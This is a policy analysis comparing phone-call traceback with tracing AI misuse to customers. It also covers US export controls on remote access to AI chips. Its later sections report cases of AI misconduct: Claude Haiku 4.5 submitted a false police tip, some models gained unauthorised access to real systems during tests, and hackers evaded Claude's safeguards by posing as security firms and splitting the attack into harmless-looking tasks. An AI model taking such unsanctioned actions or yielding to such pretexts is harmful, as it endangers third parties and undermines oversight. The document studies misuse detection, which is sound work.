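The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced broad controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, the controls have depended on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered, as well as where the chips are going. If a Chinese company opens a subsidiary in Malaysia, an exporter needs a licence to sell the subsidiary advanced chips. The bureau confirmed this in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

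But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre and use them remotely while they stayed there. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014.

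The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that companies should not be able to get around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule requires a licence to export the chips, pass them on abroad or put them to a new use. It does not treat remote access as an export, although some coverage, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes it that way. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

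### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

The rule concerns companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in one of these places. The data centre's location mostly doesn't matter, so a data centre in Norway that serves a Chinese company could fall under the rule.

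Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, covers three situations:

- Someone exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, with "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give such companies a large amount of computing. The seller needs a licence first.
- A data centre already has the chips and later begins to serve such companies on that scale. Its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips then needs a licence.
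- A data centre was already serving them before November 19, 2026. To continue, it must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The second situation matters most for compute providers, because a data centre's customers change long after it has bought its chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the duty applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Commerce will decide on applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban Chinese customers outright. This is closer to the controlled access that Egan and Heim favoured than to the ban they opposed.

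US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre therefore can't protect itself by leaving the ownership question off its sign-up form. But a provider that checks carefully and is deceived by good forgeries may have no knowledge in this sense. The know-your-customer rule for phone carriers is in principle more demanding, because it requires "effective" measures against illegal calls.

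The rule also calls for "robust due diligence" by data centres and chip exporters. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries holds a stake in a customer or controls it, directly or through other companies. This inquiry is wider than the licence test. For example, if a Singapore company's headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside the listed countries, a Chinese shareholder's 20% stake doesn't by itself trigger the licence requirement. The data centre must still look into the stake, because a minority owner may in fact control the company or use its computing.

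A data centre may also need a licence for indirect access, such as when it rents chips to a reseller whose customer is Chinese, even though it has no contract with the Chinese company. This makes the compute rule broader than the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule for phone carriers, which requires a carrier to vet only the company that hands it calls directly. A data centre has to consider both who owns its customer and who uses the chips through that customer. It has no direct relationship with these owners or users, and either may be hidden, as US officials suspect in the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed.

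The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau considers these less dangerous. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the computing only for this purpose and meet reporting requirements. The licence therefore depends on what the computing is used for, which is what a cloud company is least able to verify. A Chinese online shop could use the same type of chip to recommend products and to train a general-purpose language model.

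This part of the rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a company that buys and installs a chip in Texas does none of these. The bureau describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents computing in Texas may still face other restrictions, such as US sanctions, but the 2026 rule seems to leave open the gap that the 2024 proposal would have closed.

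The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

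The first effects have been commercial. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, but Morrison Foerster says the bureau makes "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies.

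### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The data-centre control applies only above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, multiply its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second factor makes chips comparable, since a chip can do more operations per second if each one uses fewer bits. For an H100 working in 16-bit arithmetic, the sum is:

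989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The ratings of separate chips are then added together. Dividing the threshold by the rating of one H100 gives the number of chips that a data centre can provide before it needs a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 has a rating of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold.

| Rental | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
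| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.1% |
| One server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 1% |
| 100 H100s | 1.6 million | 13% |
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 100% |
| 333 B200s | 12 million | 100% |

The computing power of linked data centres is added together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the operator needs a licence because the sites provide 15.8 million TPP in total, even though each provides only 7.9 million.

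TPP measures how fast the chips can work, not how much work they do. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on total operations, a count that grows for as long as a customer keeps renting. Under the 2026 rule, 700 H100s stay below the limit whether a company rents them for a day or for three years. A limit on speed is simpler to apply, since a data centre only has to count chips, but it allows a customer to do a lot of computing by renting for a long time.

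At the threshold, the chips can do up to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run that achieves 40% of that, a plausible figure for large models, completes about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so a company just under the threshold would need more than two years to match it. By then the model would be badly out of date. The limit therefore hinders a company that wants to train a leading model at one data centre, but it leaves plenty of room for training smaller models or running finished ones.

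A company might also spread its work across unrelated providers. Egan and Heim expected this because bank customers split up their transactions once banks had to report those above $10,000. A provider should be able to notice one customer using several accounts, since it already looks for people who evade its terms of service, but it can't see what the customer rents elsewhere. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information about such customers, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict this.

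### Small customers and individual misuse

Fraud and hacking can be done with far less computing. A single server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, which anyone may download and use without a model provider. A criminal could use such a model to write thousands of scam messages at about 1% of the threshold. Much hacking needs no AI chips at all, and the servers that worried the government in 2021 were mostly ordinary.

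Egan and Heim accepted this limit in their proposal. They acknowledged that some less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons or helped with targeted hacking. But they thought monitoring everyone who trains or runs a model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They left these dangers to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known suspects.

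The export rule also makes a data centre find out which country a large customer ultimately belongs to, which is not the criterion that matters for individual misuse. A Chinese carmaker that has never harmed anyone can rent 1,000 H100s only if its supplier holds a licence. A fraud gang in a country outside the listed group can rent eight, or even 1,000, without triggering the rule. To deal with the gang, a provider would need to know who is behind the account and keep records that connect those people with what their server did.

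Such records could be useful even if the provider never saw the content. When an attack comes from a rented server, investigators can use the server's network address to identify the cloud company, which can look up who was renting the machine at the time. A phishing email is harder to trace to a model provider because it carries no mark of the model that wrote it. But investigators still depend on what the cloud company learned about the customer at sign-up, and the 2026 rule doesn't require it to learn anything more about small customers.

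## How quickly does a phone traceback reach the caller?

Like investigators who trace an attack to a rented server, phone investigators start from the harm and depend on what the last company in the chain knows about its customer. A successful traceback usually reaches that company within a few hours or days, but it requires a response from every carrier along the call's path.

### From a complaint to a customer's name

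A robocall campaign may involve millions of calls, so the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) traces only a sample. Its *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), a page for Southeast Asian governments considering a similar system, describes how a trace works. A complaint includes a description of what happened, along with the calling number, the number called, and the date and time, which carriers need to find the call in their records. ITG staff check that there is evidence of illegality and that the requester is authorized to ask for a trace. The ITG then asks each carrier in turn which company handed it the call, until the originating carrier identifies its customer.

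The carriers in the middle don't have to hand over recordings or billing records. According to the Industry Traceback Group's *ITG Update*, each request lists the reasons for suspecting the call, and a carrier with conflicting evidence can dispute those reasons.

TransNexus, a company that makes software for phone carriers, gives the ITG's guidelines for originating carriers in its summary *Industry Traceback Group analyzes robocall tracebacks*. The originating carrier should provide information about the caller and explain either why it thinks the calls were legal or what it has done to stop them.

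### How long a traceback takes

A trace through five companies can take a week without any of them missing a deadline. Each company has 24 hours to answer, not counting weekends. If the ITG sends the first request at 9 a.m. on a Monday and every company takes the full 24 hours, the fifth answer arrives at 9 a.m. the following Monday.

Most carriers are faster than that. The Industry Traceback Group's *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021) put the average for 2020 at less than a day per hop and about four days for a whole traceback, less than half the previous average. Many carriers regularly answered within 30 minutes. In 2018 the FCC wrote that full investigations had gone from taking months to taking weeks. In June 2025 Bercu told Congress that they took "a matter of hours or days".

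Neither Bercu nor the ITG's letter to the FCC on its work in 2024 gave an average, so it is hard to tell how much the 24-hour deadline has sped up tracebacks. The FCC didn't expect a large effect, since most carriers that received requests were already answering in under 24 hours.

The four-day average presumably runs from the start of the traceback. It would therefore exclude the time the victim takes to report the call, which may be days or weeks, and the time the ITG needs to vet the complaint.

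Traces took longer when calls had passed through more companies, according to TransNexus's report on an ITG study of response times from October 2021 to March 2022. There were more companies to ask, and those furthest from the victim took longer to answer. Traces were more successful when the originating carrier was in the United States. Foreign carriers may be less familiar with tracebacks, and privacy laws in some countries restrict what they can disclose about a caller.

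### Less than 24 hours, or two to three months

According to the FCC's December 23, 2020 report to Congress, one traceback took less than 24 hours when subpoenas would have taken two to three months. This is the best-known claim about the speed of tracebacks, but it concerns a single case.

The Free State Foundation's *Report Reviews Industry Traceback Group's Efforts Against Unwanted Robocalls* (2021) reprints the full passage, in which the FCC described "a recent case" with four links between the originating carrier and the carrier of the person called. The FCC worked with the ITG to trace the call in less than 24 hours. It estimated that the trace would otherwise have taken at least four subpoenas and two to three months, but investigators didn't trace the same call both ways. The FCC didn't present the case as typical.

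The Industry Traceback Group's 2021 report and 2026 workshop page both quote the comparison without the words that limit it to one case. The FCC's 2022 report to Congress still discusses how tracebacks reduce the need for subpoenas but leaves out the example, as do its 2023 and 2025 reports.

The ITG's four-day average is a better guide to an ordinary traceback than the fastest case, and it is still 15 to 22 times faster than the FCC's estimate for subpoenas.

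Investigators still use subpoenas, but they can now send one to the ITG instead of one to every carrier. The ITG received 75 subpoenas and similar legal demands in 2020 and 330 in 2024. Since July 2022, law enforcement agencies have also been able to see in the ITG's portal which carriers appear in tracebacks and how often.

### The ITG's results for 2024

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported these figures to the FCC in May 2025:

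| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall tracebacks | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Live-scam tracebacks | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Non-responsive carriers | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks in which the carrier warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |

In a live scam call, a person talks to the victim, whom they have often chosen in advance. These calls made up 28% of the ITG's 5,014 tracebacks in 2024, twice the share in 2023. Law enforcement agencies requested over 800 of the tracebacks. They also asked the ITG to trace floods of calls meant to jam phone lines and false emergency reports meant to send armed police to someone's home.

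The workload may have grown a great deal since then. Bercu put the total number of tracebacks since the ITG began at over 20,000 as of June 2025, but the 2026 workshop page lists about 40,000. At the 2024 rate, another 20,000 would take four years, so either the pace has risen sharply or the two totals measure different things.

The fall in average hops from 5.9 to 4.9 follows an earlier rise, from 4.6 carriers per traceback in 2019 to 6.1 in 2022 (Industry Traceback Group, 2022). Shorter chains are easier to trace, but an unfinished trace also has fewer recorded hops. If the ITG includes unfinished traces in its average, the fall may not mean that calls now pass through fewer companies.

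The ITG counts a carrier as non-responsive only if it failed to answer at least three requests during the year. The count of 77 therefore excludes carriers that failed to answer one or two, although each unanswered request may have ended a trace.

The fall from 84% to 69% is probably less serious than it looks, because 2023 may have been an unusually good year. The figure was just over 70% in 2022 and averaged 73% from late 2021 to the end of 2024. The ITG gave no reason for the change. Its figure also combines warnings with disconnections, so some of the callers it counts may have kept their service.

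The FCC asked for the 2025 figures by May 1, 2026, for its next annual report to Congress. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises some observations that the ITG has also presented to FCC staff. Fewer than 10% of tracebacks ended with a foreign origin in 2025, compared with about 50% in 2020.

That should make tracing easier, because the law requires US carriers to answer traceback requests. But the ITG relies on carriers' own statements about where they are, including their filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database. It warned in 2022 that some carriers claiming to be American may have no facilities, managers or operations in the United States.

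### One missing answer can stop a trace

When a carrier doesn't answer, the ITG doesn't know which company to ask next. The signature on the call may help it continue the trace, but the company that signed a call is often not the one that originated it.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly small failure rates add up. If each company answers with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a trace through *n* companies finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. For five companies that each answer 95% of the time:

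0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 77% of these traces finish if each company answers 95% of requests, and about 95% finish if each answers 99%.

| Chance that each company answers | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

In its 2021 report, the ITG said that chains usually include four or more companies and that the longest include nine or ten, so the last column shows an extreme case.

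Real carriers don't answer independently. The ITG found that when one company in a chain failed to respond, even those that did respond were slower than usual. If missing answers tend to occur in the same chains, fewer traces fail. If each company still answered 95% of the time, between 77% and 95% of five-hop traces would finish.

A single unresponsive carrier can also stop many traces. If four companies each answer 99% of the time but the originating carrier answers only half the time, 48% of traces finish. Serious fraud cases may be closer to this example, because a scammer has good reason to prefer a carrier that ignores the ITG.

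The 69% figure in the ITG's letter covers only completed traces. If 77% of traces were completed, as in the five-hop example, and the originating carrier acted in 69% of those, callers would be warned or disconnected in 53% of all traces.

The ITG puts pressure on carriers that don't respond to traceback requests through the companies that do business with them. By late 2022, its system automatically notified the next carrier down the chain both before and after a request timed out. In October 2022, it also began showing all participating carriers a list of those that persistently failed to respond. The ITG then saw the number of traces that ended without a response generally fall relative to the number that reached a caller.

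The FCC can go further and cut a carrier off from the US network. According to the ITG's workshop page, the first shutdown under the 24-hour rule came in June 2026, after a company called SK Teleco ignored 16 tracebacks. By then the deadline had applied to all carriers for more than two years.

### A named customer may not be the culprit

A completed traceback ends with a carrier naming the customer whose account placed the call. That doesn't prove the customer broke the law. For instance, the people called may have agreed to receive the calls, or someone else may have used the account.

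A trace can also reach the right carrier without identifying the caller. An FCC letter describes two traces in which a carrier called Belthrough listed itself as the "calling party". Belthrough added that it had blocked the user, who was on a trial account.

For this reason, the ITG opposes publishing raw traceback data. In its 2022 letter, it warned that such data can make deliberately evasive companies look less to blame than they are, and other carriers look more to blame than they are. A carrier may appear in many traces because the ITG happened to trace a campaign that used that carrier's network.

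Under the system that the ITG proposes for Southeast Asia, tracebacks would identify only the chain of carriers, and investigators would get the customer's identity through the legal process of the country concerned. This would keep personal data from crossing borders, but it would add a step before investigators had a name.

Police don't always need to identify the caller straight away. In the West Virginia school case, the ITG's work helped police establish within hours that the threatening call wasn't local. They could then clear the school and return the students to their families even though, as far as Bercu's account shows, the caller was still at large.

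### Lost calls, hacked accounts and SIM boxes

A carrier can also answer on time and still stop a trace. In its 2025 letter, the ITG reported that more carriers were claiming they couldn't find the call on their networks. If one carrier names a second as the source and the second denies having handled the call, the second may be lying or keeping poor records, or the first may have dealt with an impostor using the second carrier's name.

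The ITG now holds the first carrier responsible in such cases, since that carrier accepted the call and named the company that won't cooperate. The ITG refers some of these cases for enforcement. This gives carriers a reason to find out who they are dealing with before they accept traffic.

In other cases the originating carrier identifies its customer but reports that hackers made the calls after breaking into the customer's account or phone system. Carriers gave this explanation in about 7% of completed traces in 2024. The ITG doesn't say it verified these claims, and a dishonest customer could use the same excuse. But some of the hacking is real, as in 2025 the ITG traced about 45 spoofed calls with the highest attestation to calling platforms that had been hacked. To find the culprit in such a case, investigators have to work out who broke in, and they may need more than phone records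 to do it.

SIM boxes cause a similar problem. These devices place calls through many mobile accounts, so that one large operation looks to the carrier like thousands of ordinary callers. The ITG traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024, but that number reflects its decision to look for them, not how common they are. The trace leads to a mobile account in the United States, while the people talking to the victims may be in a call centre abroad. But Bercu pointed out that a SIM box usually needs someone in the United States to run it, and the police can arrest that person.

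## How quickly can AI misuse be traced to a customer?

An AI provider can trace misuse to a customer quickly once it notices the misuse in its own traffic, but noticing it can take weeks or months. A phishing email or malware may carry no sign of which AI model wrote it, or that any model did, so a victim who has only the email has no routine way to trace it. A phone traceback, by contrast, starts from a call that every carrier along the path should have on record.

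### Three places to start

Providers detect many cases of misuse themselves. Software flags a suspicious request or pattern of requests, an analyst reviews it, and the team looks for other accounts that seem to belong to the same people. The team then closes the accounts and tries to identify who was behind them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes nine influence operations (covert efforts to sway public opinion), seven of which Anthropic found itself.

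The other two cases began with tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found a customer producing batches of 50 political tweets meant to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. In the other case, the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account supplying Russian propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. A company that receives a tip can search its accounts for a detail from the tip, such as an email address or a domain name, and check whether the matching account's activity fits. AI companies share these tips by choice, whereas US phone carriers must answer traceback requests.

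Victims and police have the most difficulty starting a trace. They must first suspect that AI was involved and guess which company's model was used. That company must then still have the logs and agree to search them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as law firms that could recover money lost in earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate their messages. The FBI published an alert about the scam in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report, but a victim who received a Telegram message from a supposed lawyer had little reason to connect it to OpenAI.

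### What can link a text or an image to an account

The most direct way to trace published text to a customer is to search the provider's logs for it. Anthropic did this with Russian state media and found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly. A Telegram post from a Sputnik channel in Moldova also matched. Even light editing can defeat an exact search, though, and on the news site RIA Novosti, Anthropic found only headlines with slight variations.

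In these cases Anthropic started with the account and looked for its output. An investigator who starts with a post has to search every customer's logs, perhaps at several providers. OpenAI tried something like this with a group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), none of these accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. That result can't show whether a person or another company's model wrote the posts.

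An identifier that appears in both places can be better evidence than the wording. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had also reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) linked other accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the users post evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one customer partly because they all ran on the same web hosting setup. These links depend on criminals being careless, so they are least likely to expose the most careful ones.

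Security firms also publish technical details of attacks, and a provider can compare these details with its own records. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on Korean-language malware, reports that the activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. Such an overlap suggests that the same group was behind both, but different groups may also share tools or servers.

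Investigators could at least use watermarks to learn which company to ask. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds that OpenAI uses for images, a signed record attached to the file showing how it was made and an invisible pattern in the pixels. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to a platform that compresses it can remove the signed record. Reading the invisible pattern requires a compatible detector. Even when a mark survives, it may identify only the model, so the provider would still have to find the account in its logs.

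Text is harder to watermark. A provider can nudge a model's choice of words to create a signal that software can later detect, but a phishing email contains few words to carry this signal, and rewriting or translating the email weakens it.

AI agents, which can use websites and other software on their own, could also carry identifiers. An agent might sign each request it sends to a website, much as a carrier signs a call, so the website's owner would know which company to contact. This would help only when the agent contacts the victim directly. If a person copies a scam message from a chatbot and sends it by hand, the victim receives no identifier. There is little evidence yet of how well agent identifiers work against misuse.

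### From first misuse to disclosure

The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims where appropriate. It published the report in November.

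The report doesn't say when the misuse began. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless on its own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, so the campaign was already under way by then.

Other published cases have similar gaps in their dates:

| Case | Earliest known activity | Provider noticed | Accounts closed | Public report |
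|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked hacking (Anthropic) | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | November 2025 |
| Fake law firms (OpenAI) | Scam known by August 2025 | Not given | By February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Campaigns about US technology policy (OpenAI) | Not given | Not given | By June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Russian state media in Moldova (Anthropic) | Before September 28, 2025 | Not given | December 2025 or later | September 2026 |
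| Software for a drone swarm (Anthropic) | Mid-May 2026 | Not given | By August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Grant application for risky virus research (Anthropic) | May 2026 | As the request arrived | May 2026 | September 2026 |

In the Moldovan case, a former editor spread false claims about the country's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company shut down from December 2025 onwards, so if the editor was already using Claude for this work before the election, the misuse lasted at least two months. In the drone case, the bans came no more than about three and a half months after the operation started.

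The virus case was much faster because Anthropic already had a classifier, software that separates dangerous requests from permitted ones, for this kind of biology. The classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and closed the accounts that same month.

These cases can't show how long detection typically takes, because they leave out misuse that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish. Publication dates are also a poor guide to when victims learned what had happened, since a provider may warn them privately months earlier.

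### A false police tip that took 81 days

Anthropic took almost twelve weeks to tell the people affected by a July 2026 incident, even though Anthropic itself was the user. It had instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about one of them.

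Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on October 7 about a false tip that Claude had submitted to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic published a report two days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

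Anthropic faced none of the usual obstacles to a trace, such as a stolen password or a reseller, and didn't need to work out who the customer was. Fortune doesn't say when Anthropic first noticed the tip, so the 81 days may include time between finding it and reporting it. The police could not have shortened the wait, because they didn't know there was anything to trace. If an ordinary API customer had caused the incident, a provider that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days would have deleted its log long before October 7.

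Anthropic had also missed more serious incidents in its own testing. On July 30 it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows how large a search of a provider's logs can be. If a search tool wrongly flagged one transcript in a million, a search of that size would produce 481 false alarms, which people would have to read to find the few real incidents. Checking the results can therefore take a long time even when the search itself is quick.

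### Detection is the slower step

Time to detect is the time from the first misuse until somebody notices it, and time to attribute is the time from then until investigators know who was responsible. When a provider finds misuse in its own logs, it can attribute it to an account almost immediately. In the state-linked case, investigators spent part of the ten days finding the campaign's other accounts. An average phone traceback took about four days in 2020, also counted from after somebody had noticed the call. The ten days and the four days are therefore roughly comparable, although a hacking campaign with many accounts is much more complicated than one phone call.

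Detection takes longer partly because harmful work can look ordinary. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run over 4,700 invented characters on its dating apps. In two weeks the characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of a normal companion app, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. Scam calls are easier for a phone company to detect, since the people who receive them often recognise them and complain.

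An attack may take only hours. In the state-linked campaign, Claude could find and exploit a weakness in one to four hours, with a few minutes of human review. In another case, criminals used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a provider that detects misuse the same day may be too late to prevent the theft, though it can still prevent later ones.

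Detection is therefore the slowest step in tracing misuse to an account. Identifying the person behind the account is a separate problem, which investigators sometimes never solve. Anthropic couldn't name the person behind the Kenyan tweets or attribute a Chinese project on anti-torpedo weapons to a specific organisation. OpenAI concluded that one of the campaigns about US technology policy probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but couldn't establish which institution its users worked for.

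When providers identify people, the evidence often comes from what those people typed. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs, services that disguise a user's network address, but repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and job. A scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. Providers also use technical evidence. In its cases against Chinese AI labs, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata and sometimes evidence from other companies, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

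An AI provider with weak identity checks may still learn who a customer is from the customer's prompts, if it keeps them long enough to read. A phone carrier can't identify a caller this way because it doesn't keep the conversation.

### When the trail leads to the wrong customer

A stolen API key makes an attacker's requests look like those of the company that owns the key. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Separately, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

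Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and didn't break into Anthropic's systems. Better customer identity checks would not have helped, because the keys belonged to real businesses. A simple trace would have led to a victim, just as a phone trace may lead to a company whose phone system has been hacked.

The owner of the key can help by checking which requests its own staff or software sent. The provider can look for a sudden change in use or connections from unfamiliar places. It may then be able to tell the thief's requests from the owner's and find the network address the thief used. But someone has to detect the theft first, and the thief may be hiding behind someone else's server, in which case investigators have to trace the thief as they would any other hacker.

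Resellers cause a different problem, because one account may serve many people. Anthropic found an account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to write a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic could see the application and identify the account, but perhaps only the reseller knew which customer had asked for it. If the reseller kept no records or refused to share them, the trace would end there, as a phone trace ends at a carrier that doesn't respond.

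Zero data retention can also leave investigators with an account but no content. The chikungunya request came from users of a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and normally hid their content by using a zero-retention service. After Anthropic closed the related accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements. Even when a provider already knows about an operator, it still has to detect the operator's new accounts.

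### Models that run without a provider

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no account to close or log to search. Wu and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 as an example of an image model that people can run outside any company's moderation.

A customer can use a hosted model to build a system that no longer needs it. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped Claude from helping with further engineering, but the finished platform could keep running because it used AI models on local computers.

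OpenAI saw a similar limit with a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, as part of a larger effort that used locally run models, especially Chinese ones. These editing requests allowed OpenAI to identify the user, but it would not have seen any of this activity if the user had relied entirely on local models.

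Ansari treats locally run models as a gap in coverage. Even among commercial services, Ansari found no mechanism that would be adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Such a state could control both the logs and the company that keeps them. The closest comparison on the phone network would be a caller who owned every carrier that handled the call.

Some people who could run a model privately use a hosted one instead. The two campaigns about US technology policy used ChatGPT to attack the American AI industry, even though Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI couldn't tell why, but hosted models may have been better or more convenient. As long as some criminals and propagandists prefer hosted models, providers will have accounts to trace.

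## Can a company's word about its own customer be trusted?

Tracing relies on what a company says about its own customer. On the phone network, that statement is a grade called the attestation, and it is only partly reliable. In August 2026, a call with the top grade was about half as likely to be a robocall as the average call. Yet the carriers with the worst robocall records gave the top grade about as often as carriers in general. AI companies also depend on statements about customers, and the people who make those statements often lose little if the statements are false.

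### Why carriers give too many As

An originating carrier chooses the grade for its own paying customers' calls. Other carriers are less likely to block calls graded A or label them as spam, so a carrier that grades generously has happier customers. In comments that the FCC quotes, Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, said that carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The FCC is also concerned that some carriers may sell better grades, for example by offering an A to customers who buy another product, and has asked for evidence.

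Some carriers may grade calls too low on purpose. The conferencing company ZipDX says they do this when they want calls to pass with less scrutiny. If a call graded C turns out to be a scam, the carrier that graded it hasn't vouched for anything.

Many wrong grades may be honest mistakes. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number. A carrier may also be unable to tell whether a customer has that right, because the customer got the number from a different carrier or is a reseller whose own users the carrier doesn't know. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC gives two explanations for wrong grades, calling vague rules the "primary cause" in one paragraph and dishonest carriers the "main driver" in the next.

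### Lingo and the fake Biden calls

Lingo Telecom had both of these gaps in its knowledge when it vouched for calls that used a cloned voice of President Biden. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life sent the calls to Lingo. Two companies therefore stood between Lingo and Kramer, and Lingo had not assigned the number that the calls displayed.

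New Hampshire voters received 9,581 of these calls on January 21, 2024, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). Lingo originated 3,978 of them and gave each one an A-level attestation. The displayed number led to a former state party chair who was urging people to write in Biden's name, the opposite of what the recording told them to do.

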